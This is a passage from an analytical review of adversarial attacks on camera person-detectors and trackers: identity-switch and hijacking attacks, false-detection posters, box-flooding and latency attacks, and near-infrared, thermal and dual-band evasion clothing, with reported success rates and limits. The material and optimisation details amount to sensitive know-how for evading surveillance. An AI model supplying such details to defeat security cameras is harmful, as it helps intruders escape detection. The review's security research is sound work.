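3. The attack stops and the real box returns, but the prediction has moved too far away to match it.
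4. The false track continues until the reserved age runs out, while the real object has no track until it reaches the hit count.

The tests used 20 driving clips, with YOLOv3 as the detector and cars as the targets. The attack needed two to three frames on average, and with three it succeeded nearly every time. But the real car was then missing from the tracker's output for only about six frames, a fifth of a second. That might matter to a car driving behind it, but would hardly affect a surveillance system. The tests were digital, and the program computed a new pattern for each attacked frame, whereas a printed pattern stays the same.

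In *F&F Attack* (short for false negatives and false positives), Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2023) applied a similar idea to whole crowds. Their program erases each person's box and puts four slightly smaller ones around its place, each shifted by a fifth of the box's width and height. The tracker assigns the person's old identity number to one of these false boxes and new numbers to the others. When the attack stops, the tracker matches the real box to one of the four tracks. If each match is equally likely, the person ends up with a new number three times out of four.

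The researchers compared the method with plain hiding and hijacking on MOT17 and MOT20, public collections of pedestrian videos for testing trackers. The table shows the share of people whose identity number changed right after the attack, for MOT17 and then MOT20.

| Tracker | Frames attacked | Plain hiding | Hijacking | Four false boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterTrack | 1 | 1.1% / 0.6% | 25.1% / 37.1% | 74.4% / 75.1% |
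| ByteTrack | 3 | 3.5% / 0.4% | 68.2% / 58.0% | 85.0% / 88.6% |
| SORT | 3 | 4.0% / 0.8% | 68.0% / 58.9% | 78.3% / 87.6% |

Hiding people for one to three frames had almost no effect, as the tolerance for gaps would suggest. Adding false boxes raised the number of identities ByteTrack assigned on MOT17 from 1,739 to 3,105, which would badly distort a visitor count. This attack was also digital. It made faint changes to the video's pixels and needed white-box access to the detector but none to the tracker.

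The researchers expect the method to do worse against trackers that also remember what each person looks like. Such a tracker stores a list of features for each person and updates it in every frame:

a_new = α · a_old + (1 − α) · f,

where a is the stored appearance, f the appearance in the current frame, and α a number between 0 and 1. If α is 0.9, one misleading frame changes the memory by only a tenth, so the old identity can win the person back.

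*Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) targets the appearance memory directly. The attack begins when the boxes of two people overlap, for instance when one walks past the other. It alters the image so that each person's features resemble the stored appearance of the other, and can also shift the centres of the boxes towards each other. If the tracker swaps the two identities, it keeps updating each memory with the wrong person, and the error can last until the end of the video.

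The researchers tested the attack on two trackers, ByteTrack and FairMOT, using videos from MOT17, MOT20 and the older 2DMOT15. FairMOT uses appearance as well as movement. The attack succeeded in over 95% of cases, altering four frames on average. Attacks that only hid people hardly reached 90%, even when they covered up to 20 frames. Again, the researchers altered video files, and nobody wore or carried an adversarial object.

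Changing the tracker's settings may stop some of these methods. *BankTweak* (2025) reports that earlier attacks fail easily if the operator adjusts the maximum distance at which two boxes still match. It therefore corrupts the stored features instead of the boxes' positions, and claims up to 11.8 times the effect of earlier attacks on MOT17 and MOT20. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) targets newer trackers that carry an internal record of each person from frame to frame.

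Dela Cruz and colleagues argue that keeping the right identity attached to each person is often closer to what matters in practice than detection in a single frame. That is true for an operator following a suspect through a station, or for a loitering alarm that restarts its timer when the identity changes. It is much less true for an intrusion alarm, because a person whose track number changes from 1 to 3 is still a person in a forbidden area, and the new track may set off a second alert.

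### A printed board that confuses a tracker

Long and colleagues attack tracking with a printed patch instead of altered image files, and describe this as the first physical attack on software that tracks several objects. The patch makes the detector draw a false box that largely overlaps the wearer's real one. In the next frame, the tracker may assign the existing identity to the false box and treat the real person as somebody new. They optimize the patch to increase the overlap between the two boxes (IoU) and lower the real box's score.

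In digital tests, the score was the number of identity switches divided by the highest number possible given the length of the attacks. With the new patch on half of the people in the MOT17 videos, the score for ByteTrack was 79.5%. The cardboard patch by Thys and colleagues reached 7.4% and the texture by Hu and colleagues 6.0%. Neither design was meant to attack a tracker, and the comparison shows that a pattern that hides people well may disturb a tracker very little. Without the reward for overlapping boxes, the new patch reached only 7.2%. MOT17 was among the videos used to compute the new patch, which probably helped. On MOT20, its score against ByteTrack was 53.9%.

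For the physical test, the team computed three patches for FairMOT, printed them on foam boards 50 centimetres square and tried them against ByteTrack. ByteTrack gave a pedestrian carrying a board an extra box and changed the pedestrian's identity number within 30 frames. When the carrier walked in front of someone else, that person's number changed too. A free-standing board had the same effect on a person who walked behind it. Boards that were white, black or printed with an ordinary photograph left the numbers unchanged, so covering part of the body doesn't explain the result.

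The boards worked only at close range, between 0.8 and 4.1 metres depending on the patch. They generally had to face the camera to within 15 degrees, although one patch worked at up to 30. They worked better in fairly dark scenes. The evidence is mostly example scenes, with no count of how many walks ended in an identity switch.

None of this would help an intruder stay unnoticed, because the detector draws two boxes for the person carrying the object, and either one can trigger an alarm for a person in the area.

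### Several cameras

Several cameras may view the same person from different distances and angles, which Nguyen and colleagues count among the main obstacles to physical attacks. If any camera can raise the alarm, the wearer has to evade all of them. If he has a 45% chance of evading each camera and the results are independent, he evades two cameras about 20% of the time and three about 9%.

The results are unlikely to be independent, because the cameras look at the same body at the same moment. Suppose a man has one print on his chest and another on his back, and each works as long as it faces the camera to within 30 degrees. He could fool two cameras at opposite ends of a corridor, since one would face his chest and the other his back. But if the cameras' lines of sight cross at right angles, one sees him from the side whenever the other sees a print well, so his chance of getting past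 both is far below the product of his chances of getting past each one.

Clothes with a pattern on every side reduce this problem but don't remove it. The garments by Hu and colleagues were least effective from the side, and a second camera may have that view. If the cameras run different detectors, one pattern has to fool both models at once, from two directions.

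## Can an object make the system report a person who is not there?

A life-size cardboard figure can make the system report a person who is not there, even without a computed pattern. Bagley and colleagues could test their patches on cardboard celebrities only because the detector already scored the flat figures as people. A single camera doesn't measure depth, so a picture of a person can look much like a person. *Ghost Attack* (2026), a paper on fooling face recognition, describes how Nassi and co-workers projected images of pedestrians into a street scene to make driver-assistance cameras treat them as real obstacles.

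Mannequins, advertisements and reflections can cause the same error by accident. Frigate and the Axis software both check for movement, so a mannequin in a shop window should rarely trigger an alarm in either. A reflection in a glass door moves with the person it shows and can pass both checks. The system may then report somebody inside a marked area who is on the pavement outside. The cardboard figures and the projections show that such errors happen, but an owner can't use them to estimate how many false alarms to expect in a week.

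### What the pattern has to add

A guard who looks at an alert caused by a photograph will recognise the photograph and take it down. The cause is less obvious when it is a computed pattern, which can look like meaningless blotches. *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical patch on a road that makes a driverless car swerve to avoid a car that isn't there. A bystander would see the patch but not understand why the car swerved.

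A hiding attack has to lower the score of every box that fits the wearer, while an appearing attack needs only one box above the detection threshold. But the print has to supply all the evidence for that box, and the detector has to label it as a person. Suppose a poster gets a box confidence of 0.9, a "kite" probability of 0.6 and a "person" probability of 0.3. Its person score is only 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, which is too low to trigger the alarm.

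### A small pattern inside a large one

A poster also has to work at different distances. YOLOv3 reports a person if any of its three grids detects one. Zhao and colleagues targeted only the finest grid, which has 52 by 52 cells and detects small objects. This grid is the easiest to fool because each small object covers few pixels.

From far away, the whole poster is small enough for this grid, but close up it covers many cells and only its centre is small enough. The researchers therefore nested one pattern inside another. Their program pastes the poster into images at various sizes. It adjusts all the poster's pixels when the poster appears small, and only those in the centre when it appears large. This trains the centre to work at short range and the whole poster to work at long range.

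In each image, the program finds the grid cell at the poster's centre and tries to minimise

(1 − C) + β · Σ |p_j − y_j|².

C is the box confidence in that cell, p_j is the probability of class j, and y_j is the value the attacker wants for that class, which is high for the chosen class and low for all others. The weight β balances the two parts. The first part makes the detector report an object, and the second gives the object the chosen label.

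The team printed a poster 60 centimetres square, designed to make the detector report a stop sign, and filmed it with phones. On a cloudy day, YOLOv3 reported a stop sign in over 98% of frames at 5 to 10 metres, at every angle up to 60 degrees. At 10 to 15 metres, the rate was above 70% at angles up to 45 degrees. With the poster straight ahead, the rate stayed above 80% out to 25 metres. On a sunny day, the poster worked well between 5 and 15 metres at angles up to 45 degrees, but its success rate fell steeply beyond 15 metres because of reflections. Eykholt and co-workers had tested an earlier attack of this kind only up to about three metres.

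The poster worked best close up and from the front, whereas the team's hiding pattern did better far away and from the side. The poster's limits suit someone who wants to cause false alarms, because he can choose where to put it and turn it towards the camera. An intruder in a patterned shirt has less control over distance and angle because he has to follow his route.

Zhao and colleagues also ran other detectors on the recordings. Outdoors, the poster fooled Faster R-CNN in 48% of frames, R-FCN in 47%, Mask R-CNN in 56% and SSD in 8%. Their hiding pattern, also computed on YOLOv3, fooled Mask R-CNN in only 9% of outdoor frames. The researchers suggest that Mask R-CNN is very sensitive to stop signs, which makes it easier to create a false one than to hide a real one. If the same holds for people, a detector tuned to miss nobody would be easier to trigger with a poster. But the surroundings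 also matter greatly, since the poster fooled Mask R-CNN in only 2% of indoor frames.

The paper lists "person" as one of three things its posters can imitate, but gives figures only for the stop sign. A sign is flat, always has the same shape and colours, and fits on a 60-centimetre poster at close to its real size, none of which is true of a standing adult. At ten metres, the poster looks about as tall as an adult 28 metres away, so a system that checks whether a person's size fits their position could reject the detection.

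### Sixty patches in public places

Braunegg and colleagues at the MITRE Corporation, an American research organisation, included "person" among their ten target classes. They computed a round and a square patch for each class on each of three detectors, and printed all 60 patches about 25 centimetres wide. Twenty volunteers took 1,011 pictures of the patches with phones in public places, from whatever distance and angle they liked.

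The table shows the share of pictures in which a detector drew at least one box with a score above 0.3 on a patch. Each detector was tested here only with patches computed using that detector.

| Detector | Intended label, image files | Intended label, photographs | Any label, image files | Any label, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
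| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

Getting the detector to report something was much easier than getting it to report the intended object. It often labelled round patches as kites, umbrellas or doughnuts, and square ones as televisions, handbags or books. None of these labels would trigger an alarm set for people. On detectors other than the one used to make them, the photographed patches produced the intended label in 0 to 14% of cases. The paper gives no separate rate for "person".

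Much of the drop from image files to photographs comes from the patches' smaller size in the photographs rather than the usual loss from printing. The pasted patches covered 5 to 25% of the image, while the photographed patches typically covered about 2%. Among patches that covered less than 10%, the rate for the intended label was 7% in image files and 15% in photographs for Faster R-CNN, 3% and 1% for SSD, and 5% and 1% for RetinaNet.

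Patches worked far better when they filled more of the picture. In photographs where the patch covered 10 to 20% of the picture, it produced the intended label in all 9 cases for Faster R-CNN, 9 of 22 (41%) for SSD and 6 of 16 (38%) for RetinaNet. These samples are small, and a patch would rarely cover that much of a surveillance camera's view. A patch 25 centimetres wide covers a tenth of the picture only if the whole view is about a metre across, so it would have to hang right in front of the camera.

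Long and colleagues' boards are more direct evidence that a print can create a false "person" detection, though they only added a bounding box to a real pedestrian at close range.

### Thousands of boxes at once

*Daedalus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019) attacked non-maximum suppression, the step that deletes overlapping duplicate boxes. Two square boxes, each 100 pixels wide, with centres 20 pixels apart horizontally, share two thirds of their combined area, so with an overlap limit of 0.5 the system deletes one. If both shrink to 10 pixels wide around the same centres, they no longer touch, and the system keeps both.

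The attack therefore raises the boxes' scores and makes them smaller. For the boxes of the chosen class, it minimises the average of

(s − 1)² + (w · h / (W · H))²,

where s is a box's score, w and h are its width and height, and W and H are those of the image. The researchers also tried to reduce the overlaps directly, but YOLOv3's candidate boxes form almost 57 million pairs. Shrinking the boxes took 22 minutes per picture instead of 40 and succeeded more often.

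YOLOv3 drew 812 boxes on 100 ordinary photographs and 286,469 on the altered versions. The attack can also be limited to a single class, and the paper shows examples for "person". All the alterations were digital and computed separately for each image.

The physical results were much more limited. Wang and colleagues filmed a scene, computed a poster for it and tested three sizes indoors. The largest worked at distances of 0.2 to 1.8 metres and at angles of up to 19.5 degrees to the side and 12 degrees up or down. In their demonstration, an inventory system reported false items around a laptop and a monitor. They name surveillance as a possible target but did not test a surveillance system.

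For a simple alarm, thousands of false detections are no worse than one, but they would matter more to a system that counts visitors or to one that becomes too slow to process the video.

### Slowing the system down

The work of comparing boxes grows roughly with the square of their number. Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) used this in *Phantom Sponges* to slow a detector by adding the same faint pattern to every image. The pattern created phantom boxes but preserved the detections of real objects, so the attack could go unnoticed for longer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) report in *Overload* that their attack can make a single image take ten times as long as usual to process. Both attacks altered image files.

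A large increase in candidate boxes doesn't always cause a long delay. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that raised their number from 101 to about 19,000. Processing time rose only from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds per image, which still allows 24 images a second, so a surveillance system that analyses five a second would not fall behind.

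The survey also discusses an independent check by Monteuuis and co-workers, who tried four such attacks, including the three above, on 15 YOLO models. An attack made for one model did not work on other YOLO versions or model sizes. The models also limit the number of boxes that reach the duplicate removal step to 25,000 in YOLOv5 and 8,000 in YOLOv8. On a graphics processor, the delay stayed under 100 milliseconds. On an ordinary processor, it could reach two seconds with YOLOv5 but stayed under half a second with YOLOv8. The team estimated these delays by timing the step with artificial boxes instead of measuring each attack on each device.

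At half a second per frame, a camera would still analyse about 20 frames during a ten-second walk. At two seconds per frame it would analyse only five, which could help somebody who also wears a hiding pattern. A recorder that processes several cameras in turn might slow down for all of them if the pattern that causes the delay appears in one camera's view.

Detectors that skip duplicate removal avoid this delay, but the extra boxes can still overload the tracker. Gu and colleagues cite a digital test in which faint changes to the images made the whole process take 1.09 to 1.47 times as long. With changes four times as strong, it took up to 13.5 times as long.

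Physical slowdown attacks exist for driving systems. According to the survey, one team projected patterns that caused an average delay of 2.5 seconds, and another reported delays of up to 8.1 seconds. To use projected patterns against a building's surveillance system, an attacker would have to keep a projector aimed at something in the camera's view.

### From a false box to a false alarm

The stop sign results show that a poster can produce false detections reliably enough to satisfy rules that require several in a row. But in many of their tests, Zhao and colleagues moved the camera while the poster stood still. A surveillance camera is usually fixed, so a poster on a wall would fail the same movement checks as a mannequin. The attacker could use a banner that flaps in the wind, but the flapping would also bend the pattern. If he carried the poster, the camera would have a real person to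 detect. The Zhao, Braunegg and Wang groups tested only the detector's output, not alert rules.

These experiments did not measure the effect on guards, but false alerts would plausibly distract them. If a guard needs 15 seconds to check an alert, 40 false ones an hour take up ten minutes. He may also start to dismiss alerts from that camera without looking closely. However, every false alert shows him the object that caused it, so he can send somebody to remove it, whereas a successful hiding attack produces no alert for him to check.

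Owners might also change the settings or switch alerts off. Manufacturers added person detectors largely because motion alarms sounded too often, which suggests that users tolerate few false alarms. An owner who raises the detection threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 to stop false alarms from a poster would also make the system miss an intruder whose shirt lowers his score to 0.6. If the owner excludes the area around the poster from detection, an intruder could cross that area undetected in ordinary clothes.

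## What changes at night, when cameras use infrared?

A shirt that hides its wearer by day will probably lose much of its effect after dark, because infrared cameras hardly record its colours. Many ordinary surveillance cameras switch to near-infrared at night. They light the scene with lamps that people can't see, usually at a wavelength of about 850 nanometres, and record the reflections. Thermal cameras are separate devices used to monitor perimeters and other dark places. They need no lamp because they record the heat that objects radiate, at wavelengths roughly ten times as long.

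### Why the print fades

By day, a filter keeps infrared light away from the camera's sensor so that colours look natural. When it gets dark, the camera removes the filter and turns on small infrared lamps around the lens. Niu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Physics-Based Adversarial Attack on Near-Infrared Human Detector for Nighttime Surveillance Camera Systems*, explain why clothing patterns can then disappear. The sensor's red, green and blue pixels respond almost equally at 850 nanometres, so the picture turns grey. Most clothing dyes also reflect about the same share of light at this wavelength, even if their colours differ, so a brightly patterned shirt can look plain and pale. The researchers photographed ordinary clothes, not adversarial prints. Part of an adversarial print may remain visible because some black inks absorb near-infrared light.

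In a thermal image, a surface looks bright if it gives off a lot of radiation. The power per square metre is

M = ε · σ · T⁴,

where T is the absolute temperature, σ a physical constant and ε the emissivity, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the material. Cloth at 30 °C with an emissivity of 0.95 gives off about 450 watts per square metre. Differently coloured inks on the same cloth have nearly the same temperature and emissivity, so the thermal camera records one even surface.

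Sunlight can make an exception, because dark colours absorb more of it and get warmer. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CDUPatch*, used this to make a printed board that shows a pattern in both visible and thermal images. They estimate the surface temperature as

T = ( α·G / (ε·σ) + T_air⁴ )^(1/4),

where G is the strength of the sunlight and α the share of it that the colour absorbs, about 0.9 for black and 0.2 for white. With 500 watts of sunlight per square metre, air at 20 °C and an emissivity of 0.95, the formula gives 81 °C for black and 37 °C for white. Real differences are smaller, because the formula ignores cooling by the air.

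The researchers put their boards on car roofs and filmed them from drones. They argue that the thermal pattern persists under clouds because some sunlight always gets through. But after sunset no sunlight heats the boards, and the different colours soon reach the same temperature, so the method fails when a thermal camera is most useful.

### A pattern for near-infrared cameras

At 850 nanometres, contrast has to come from the material instead of the dye. Niu and colleagues used retroreflective material, which sends light back towards its source from almost any angle, as safety vests do. The camera's infrared lamps sit around its lens, so the light returns to the camera and the material looks white, even if it looks black to the eye. The dark parts are a plastic that reflects little near-infrared light. If the lamps were well away from the lens, the retroreflective parts would no longer look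 white and the attack would fail.

The researchers used digital bodies to decide which parts should be bright and which dark. They divided the body's surface into 31 parts and posed the bodies using recordings of human movement. In one version, the head, hands and feet had to stay dark because they are hard to cover. That left 26 parts to vary, which gives about 67 million possible patterns, too many to test all of them.

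Their program therefore imitates natural selection. It keeps 1,000 patterns at a time, places bodies with each pattern in front of real night-time backgrounds, and reads the detector's average confidence cᵢ for each one. The chance of selecting pattern i for the next round is

pᵢ = fᵢ / Σ fⱼ, with fᵢ = (c_max − cᵢ) / (c_max − c_min).

If the detector's average confidence is 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 for three patterns, their chances of being selected are zero, one third and two thirds. The program then swaps parts between selected patterns and occasionally changes a part from dark to bright or the reverse. The attack is black-box because it uses only the detector's scores.

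In the digital test, the pattern hid 46.6% of the figures from the standard small version of YOLOv5, and 56.2% when only the head had to stay dark. Making the figures all white except for a dark head hid 23.2% of them, and random patterns hid 12.9%.

The team also retrained the detector on 13,000 near-infrared video frames, which made it much easier to fool. It then missed 93.4% of figures with the computed pattern, but also 79.8% of those with random patterns and 75.9% of plain black ones. Niu and colleagues conclude that near-infrared images contain too little variety to train a robust detector. However, their footage showed only 13 people, and the digital figures were flat shapes in pure black and white. The retrained detector may have failed to recognise these unnatural figures as people, and a manufacturer with more varied footage might not have this problem.

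For the physical test, the researchers put the materials on real clothes and used the standard detector. They photographed moving people from all sides. The "hidden" columns show how much detections fell compared with ordinary clothes.

| Distance | Detected in ordinary clothes | Hidden by an all-white covering | Hidden by the computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 metres | 100% | 32.6% | 76.2% |
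| 4 metres | 98.8% | 33.7% | 91.2% |
| 5 metres | 96.3% | 28.3% | 96.4% |

The all-white covering did far worse than the computed pattern, so making the wearer bright explains only part of the effect. The pattern did better on real people than on the digital figures, the reverse of what usually happens with printed shirts. The paper does not explain this or report results separately for each pose.

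The pattern also worked better farther from the camera. At three metres the dark plastic no longer looked fully black, and the head, hands and feet were easier to see. The detector's average confidence for people in ordinary clothes was also lower at five metres (0.72) than at three (0.89). The researchers infer that the method suits surveillance cameras, which usually hang farther from the people they film, but they did not test it beyond five metres.

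### Hiding from heat

Attacks on thermal detectors began with warm objects. In 2021 Xiaopei Zhu and co-workers mounted small light bulbs on a board so that their heat formed a pattern. A year later they made clothes with aerogel, a lightweight insulating material that keeps body heat from reaching the outer surface. Another group then tried HotCold Block, a set of warming and cooling pastes worn on the body. Later designs used insulating patches and a program that chose their shape and position.

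A thermal pattern has no colours to adjust and often only two or three levels of brightness, so its effect depends mostly on its shape. An attack on visible-light cameras therefore usually fails on infrared ones, and vice versa. *Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors* (2023) gives this as the reason for combining a coloured poster with a cold patch, though to hide vehicles rather than people.

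### Fooling both sensors at once

Some systems use both a visible and a thermal image of the same scene. Early fusion merges the two images before detection, middle fusion merges the features a network extracts from each image, and late fusion merges the detections from each. A system can also run two independent detectors and keep their results separate.

If an attack affects only the visible or only the thermal image, the system can still find the person in the other. To affect both, Kim, Yu and Ro laid a transparent film over a printed pattern in *Multispectral Invisible Coating* (2023). The film lets about 70% of visible light through but has an emissivity of 0.06, so it gives off far less heat radiation than cloth at the same temperature. This film, a second one with an emissivity of 0.4, and the bare fabric gave them three levels of thermal brightness.

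They made a suit from this material to hide people from a middle-fusion detector. To compute and test the pattern for surveillance scenes, they collected 3,000 pairs of visible and thermal images, half by day and half at night, at 293 places such as entrances, hallways and pavements. One drawback of the film is that it dims and tints the print beneath it.

Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, avoided this by putting the print and a thin metal film side by side. Each small square of their shirt and trousers is either printed fabric or film. In simplified form, they describe a square as

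X = p · (printed colour, body heat) + (1 − p) · (film colour, film heat),

where p is 1 for fabric and 0 for film. The program can calculate small improvements only if p may take values in between, but a tailor can't make a square that is 60% fabric and 40% film in the same spot.

In each round, the program therefore picks about 70% of the squares at random, fixes each as fabric or film, and adjusts only their colours. In the remaining squares, it freezes the colours and adjusts p. This raised the success rate in the digital test from 46–88%, depending on the detector, to at least 98.8%.

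Five volunteers then wore the clothes indoors and outdoors, in the morning, at noon, in the afternoon and at nightfall. The team filmed 116 videos with a phone and a thermal camera, from all sides and from 2 to 15 metres away. The table shows the share of people the detector missed in 5,220 pairs of images. The older patch in the fourth column comes from *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023), and the volunteers held it in their hands.

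| Detector | Ordinary clothes | Random pattern | Older patch | Computed clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 15.2% | 15.6% | 33.4% | 73.5% |
| Middle fusion | 19.6% | 21.5% | 33.3% | 76.5% |
| Late fusion | 15.3% | 15.3% | 27.6% | 79.2% |
| Visible image only | 9.4% | 8.8% | 21.0% | 61.2% |
| Thermal image only | 11.6% | 9.7% | 22.2% | 64.4% |

Clothes with fabric and film arranged at random hid people no better than ordinary clothes, so the effect comes from the specific arrangement. But the detectors missed up to a fifth of people in ordinary clothes, partly because Zhu and colleagues set the detection threshold at 0.6 and counted a badly placed bounding box as a miss.

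The last two rows matter if the system raises an alarm when either detector finds a person, because the wearer then has to evade both. With evasion rates of 61.2% and 64.4%, the wearer could evade both in as few as 26% of image pairs or as many as 61%, depending on how often the two misses coincide. If the misses were independent, the figure would be about 39%. The fused detectors missed the wearer more often than this, so merging the images did not by itself make the system safer.

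Zhu and colleagues computed patterns for particular detectors with white-box access, and these patterns did not always work on other detectors. In image files, the pattern computed for the early-fusion detector hid the person from the late-fusion detector in only 11.2% of cases. A pattern computed on all the detector types together succeeded in 76.4% to 99.0% of cases against four detectors that had not been used to compute it.

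In *ACAttack*, Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2025) attack a tracker that combines visible and infrared sensors. Their patch has a layer for each sensor, and both layers have the same outline, which makes the patch easier to apply. They report that the attack succeeded in digital and physical tests.

### A T-shirt that changes when heated

A garment covered in blotches or metal film attracts attention all day. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a garment that looks like a plain black T-shirt until its wearer switches on a heater. The group, which also printed boards to confuse trackers, presented it in June 2026 at CVPR, a large computer vision conference.

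The shirt's black dye turns transparent at around 30 °C, revealing a coloured pattern computed to fool a visible-light detector. The heated areas also form a warm shape that disturbs a thermal detector. The pattern begins to appear after 30 seconds of heating and is complete after 50, so the wearer has to switch the heater on before coming into view. The shirt turns black again when it cools.

Because the dye starts to change at about 28 °C, strong sun or body heat might reveal the pattern without the heater. The team notes that another dye mixture would start to change at a different temperature.

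In tests on image files, one part of the attack was much stronger than the other. The first two columns show success on visible-light photographs from the INRIA collection, and the last two show success on thermal images from LLVIP, a collection of street scenes in low light. Adversarial Infrared Blocks is an older thermal design included for comparison.

| Detector | Visible, new pattern | Visible, Leuven patch | Thermal, new pattern | Thermal, older design |
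|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 54.4% | 34.6% | 85.4% | 72.7% |
| YOLOv5 | 49.9% | 31.4% | 88.6% | 75.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | 46.8% | 29.7% | 83.3% | 70.3% |
| DETR, a transformer | 38.4% | 25.2% | 80.2% | 65.8% |

The attack is weaker in visible light than in infrared. If these rates held for one person in view of both cameras, a YOLOv5 system that accepted a detection from either camera would miss the wearer at most half the time.

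The researchers printed the ten patterns that had done best in image files on shirts. They filmed people wearing the shirts and people in ordinary clothes in a room, a lift, a shopping mall and a street, using a drone's camera that records both bands. They report success above 80% across these scenes, much higher than the visible pattern achieved in image files, although printed patterns usually do worse when filmed. Choosing the best ten may explain some of the difference, but the main text gives no breakdown by scene, sensor or detector. It mostly shows single frames in which the detectors miss the wearer and find the people nearby.

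In the examples, the shirt worked at distances up to 30 metres and viewing angles up to 35 degrees. Beyond 30 metres, the coloured pattern became too small and blurred to fool the visible-light detector, but the thermal part still worked. The team ran separate detectors on the visible and thermal images, so these tests don't show how well the shirt would work against a detector that merges the two.

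### From day into night

None of these studies filmed the same garment with an ordinary surveillance camera before and after the camera switched from colour to near-infrared. Niu and colleagues' materials can look like ordinary dark clothing by day, which helps the wearer blend in but gives no reason to expect a visible-light detector to miss them. The heated shirt may instead fail at night, because its coloured pattern might fade at 850 nanometres and a near-infrared camera can't record the heater's warmth.

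Among attacks on systems that combine visible and thermal images, the clothes by Zhu and colleagues come closest to being shown to work at night. Zhu and colleagues tested them from morning to nightfall, and the detectors missed the wearers about three quarters of the time. But the paper gives only averages over all times of day, which could hide a lower success rate at nightfall. For example, if three quarters of the images came from daylight and the clothes worked in 85% of those, a success rate of 45% at nightfall would still give an average of 75%.

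## What has been shown against cameras on the market?

Public tests have made a Wyze home camera's detection model, an Imou home camera and a Flock roadside camera miss their targets. None of these tests shows how often a patterned garment would get a walking person past a product without an alert. In the Wyze test, researchers held up ordinary photographs and read the model's scores through their own program. In the Imou test, only one reviewer walked past the camera, and the Flock test used a car as its target.

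The simplest way to test a product is to extract its model and run it on edited image files. A tester can also print the object, photograph it and run the model on the photograph. Only a test that uses an unaltered camera and checks whether an alert arrives covers every step from exposure to alarm.

The number of attempts also matters. Suppose a shirt gets its wearer past a camera on 30% of walks. A reporter who tries it once has a 30% chance of concluding that it works. A tester needs 29 walks in a row without an alert to be 95% confident that the camera detects the wearer on fewer than one walk in ten. If the camera detected the wearer on exactly one walk in ten, the chance of 29 straight misses would be 0.9 to the 29th power, or just under 5%.

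| | Wyze Cam V3 Pro | Imou home camera | Flock plate reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tested it | Researchers at a security company | One reviewer for Mozilla | The pattern's maker and a YouTube channel |
| Access | Full control of the camera and its model | The owner's phone app | The camera's confidence score |
| Object | Printed photographs of a car and a dog | Clothes and glasses on sale | A computed pattern wrapped around a car |
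| Target | A person | One person walking | A Toyota Yaris |
| Number of trials | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Control | The same picture with the photograph masked out | A walk without the products | The same car without the wrap |
| Changes of light or ground | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Published as | Technical blog post with scores | Short consumer review | Video and press reports, without alert logs |

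### Photographs held up to a Wyze camera

The Wyze Cam is an inexpensive home camera with a small built-in detection model. In *AI'll Be Watching You*, Tracey, Schulz and colleagues (2024) took full control of a V3 Pro, found the model in its software and wrote a program that could give the model any image and read its scores. They work for HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, and presented the research at DEF CON, a hacker conference.

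The model has five classes: person, vehicle, pet, package and face. It takes images of 448 by 256 pixels, so a person who fills half the height of the picture is 128 pixels tall, and a chest print a quarter of the person's height is 32 pixels tall. The owner gets an alert only if the person's score is above 0.5. The team masked parts of an image and found that the model doesn't count a face alone as a person.

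For their physical test, the researchers used existing pictures rather than computing a pattern. They pasted pictures from the other classes over photographs of a person, noted which pictures and positions lowered the person's score most, and printed a few of the best.

When a person held up a picture of a car taped to a board, the model detected a vehicle with a score of 0.87 and no person. When the team masked out the car in the same photograph, the model detected the person with a score of 0.82. The mask covered the same part of the body, so the model had missed the person because of how the car looked, not because the board hid part of the body. A picture of a dog had a weaker effect. The person's score was 0.45, just below the threshold, and rose to 0.81 when the dog was masked out.

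The team obtained these scores by running single photographs through its own program on a camera whose software it had modified, so the scores do not establish that an unaltered camera would not have sent an alert. The researchers inferred from the threshold that the picture with the dog would not have triggered one. In normal use, the camera would have had more frames in which to detect the person. An owner who had also switched on alerts for vehicles or pets might have received one of those, since the model scored the dog at 0.74.

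Tracey and colleagues concluded that the pictures were not viable for a realistic attack, because the effect was inconsistent and slight changes in distance or angle could undo it. This conclusion is more credible because a company that sells AI security has some reason to make such a weakness look serious.

SC Media's *AI trickery* (2024) announced that the hack "turns crooks into dogs" and described two separate results. One was the printed dog. For the other, the researchers changed files on the camera, for instance so that the model labelled a person as a package. An attacker who can change those files doesn't need a printed object. SC Media also reported Schulz's remark that camera makers typically put basic AI functions on the device and promote a paid cloud service for more. A trick that works on the small model in the camera may therefore fail for a customer who pays for the larger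 one in the cloud.

Extracting the model is probably the more important result, because an attacker who buys one such camera could gain white-box access to the detector in every camera with the same software. Tracey and colleagues announced a second part about using computed attacks in the physical world, but the first part reports no computed pattern used there.

### One reviewer in front of an Imou camera

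Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review* comes closer to ordinary use, because it used an unaltered commercial camera and a clothed person as the target. The reviewer set up a camera from Imou, a popular consumer brand in Europe, to notify her phone whenever it detected a human. She walked past it first without any of the products, then wearing each one in turn.

The reviewer passed undetected in all four products from the seller Yelo Pomelo and in every garment from AntiAI Clothing. Glasses from Reflectacles, which block or reflect infrared light, stopped her iPhone from recognising her face. They did not prevent the alert, as one would expect, since they leave the whole body in view. The review covers three more clothing brands but gives no separate camera results for them.

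It also leaves out the number of walks, the distance and the light. Chance alone is still an unlikely explanation. If the camera normally detects nine walkers out of ten, it will miss four independent walks in a row only once in 10,000 attempts.

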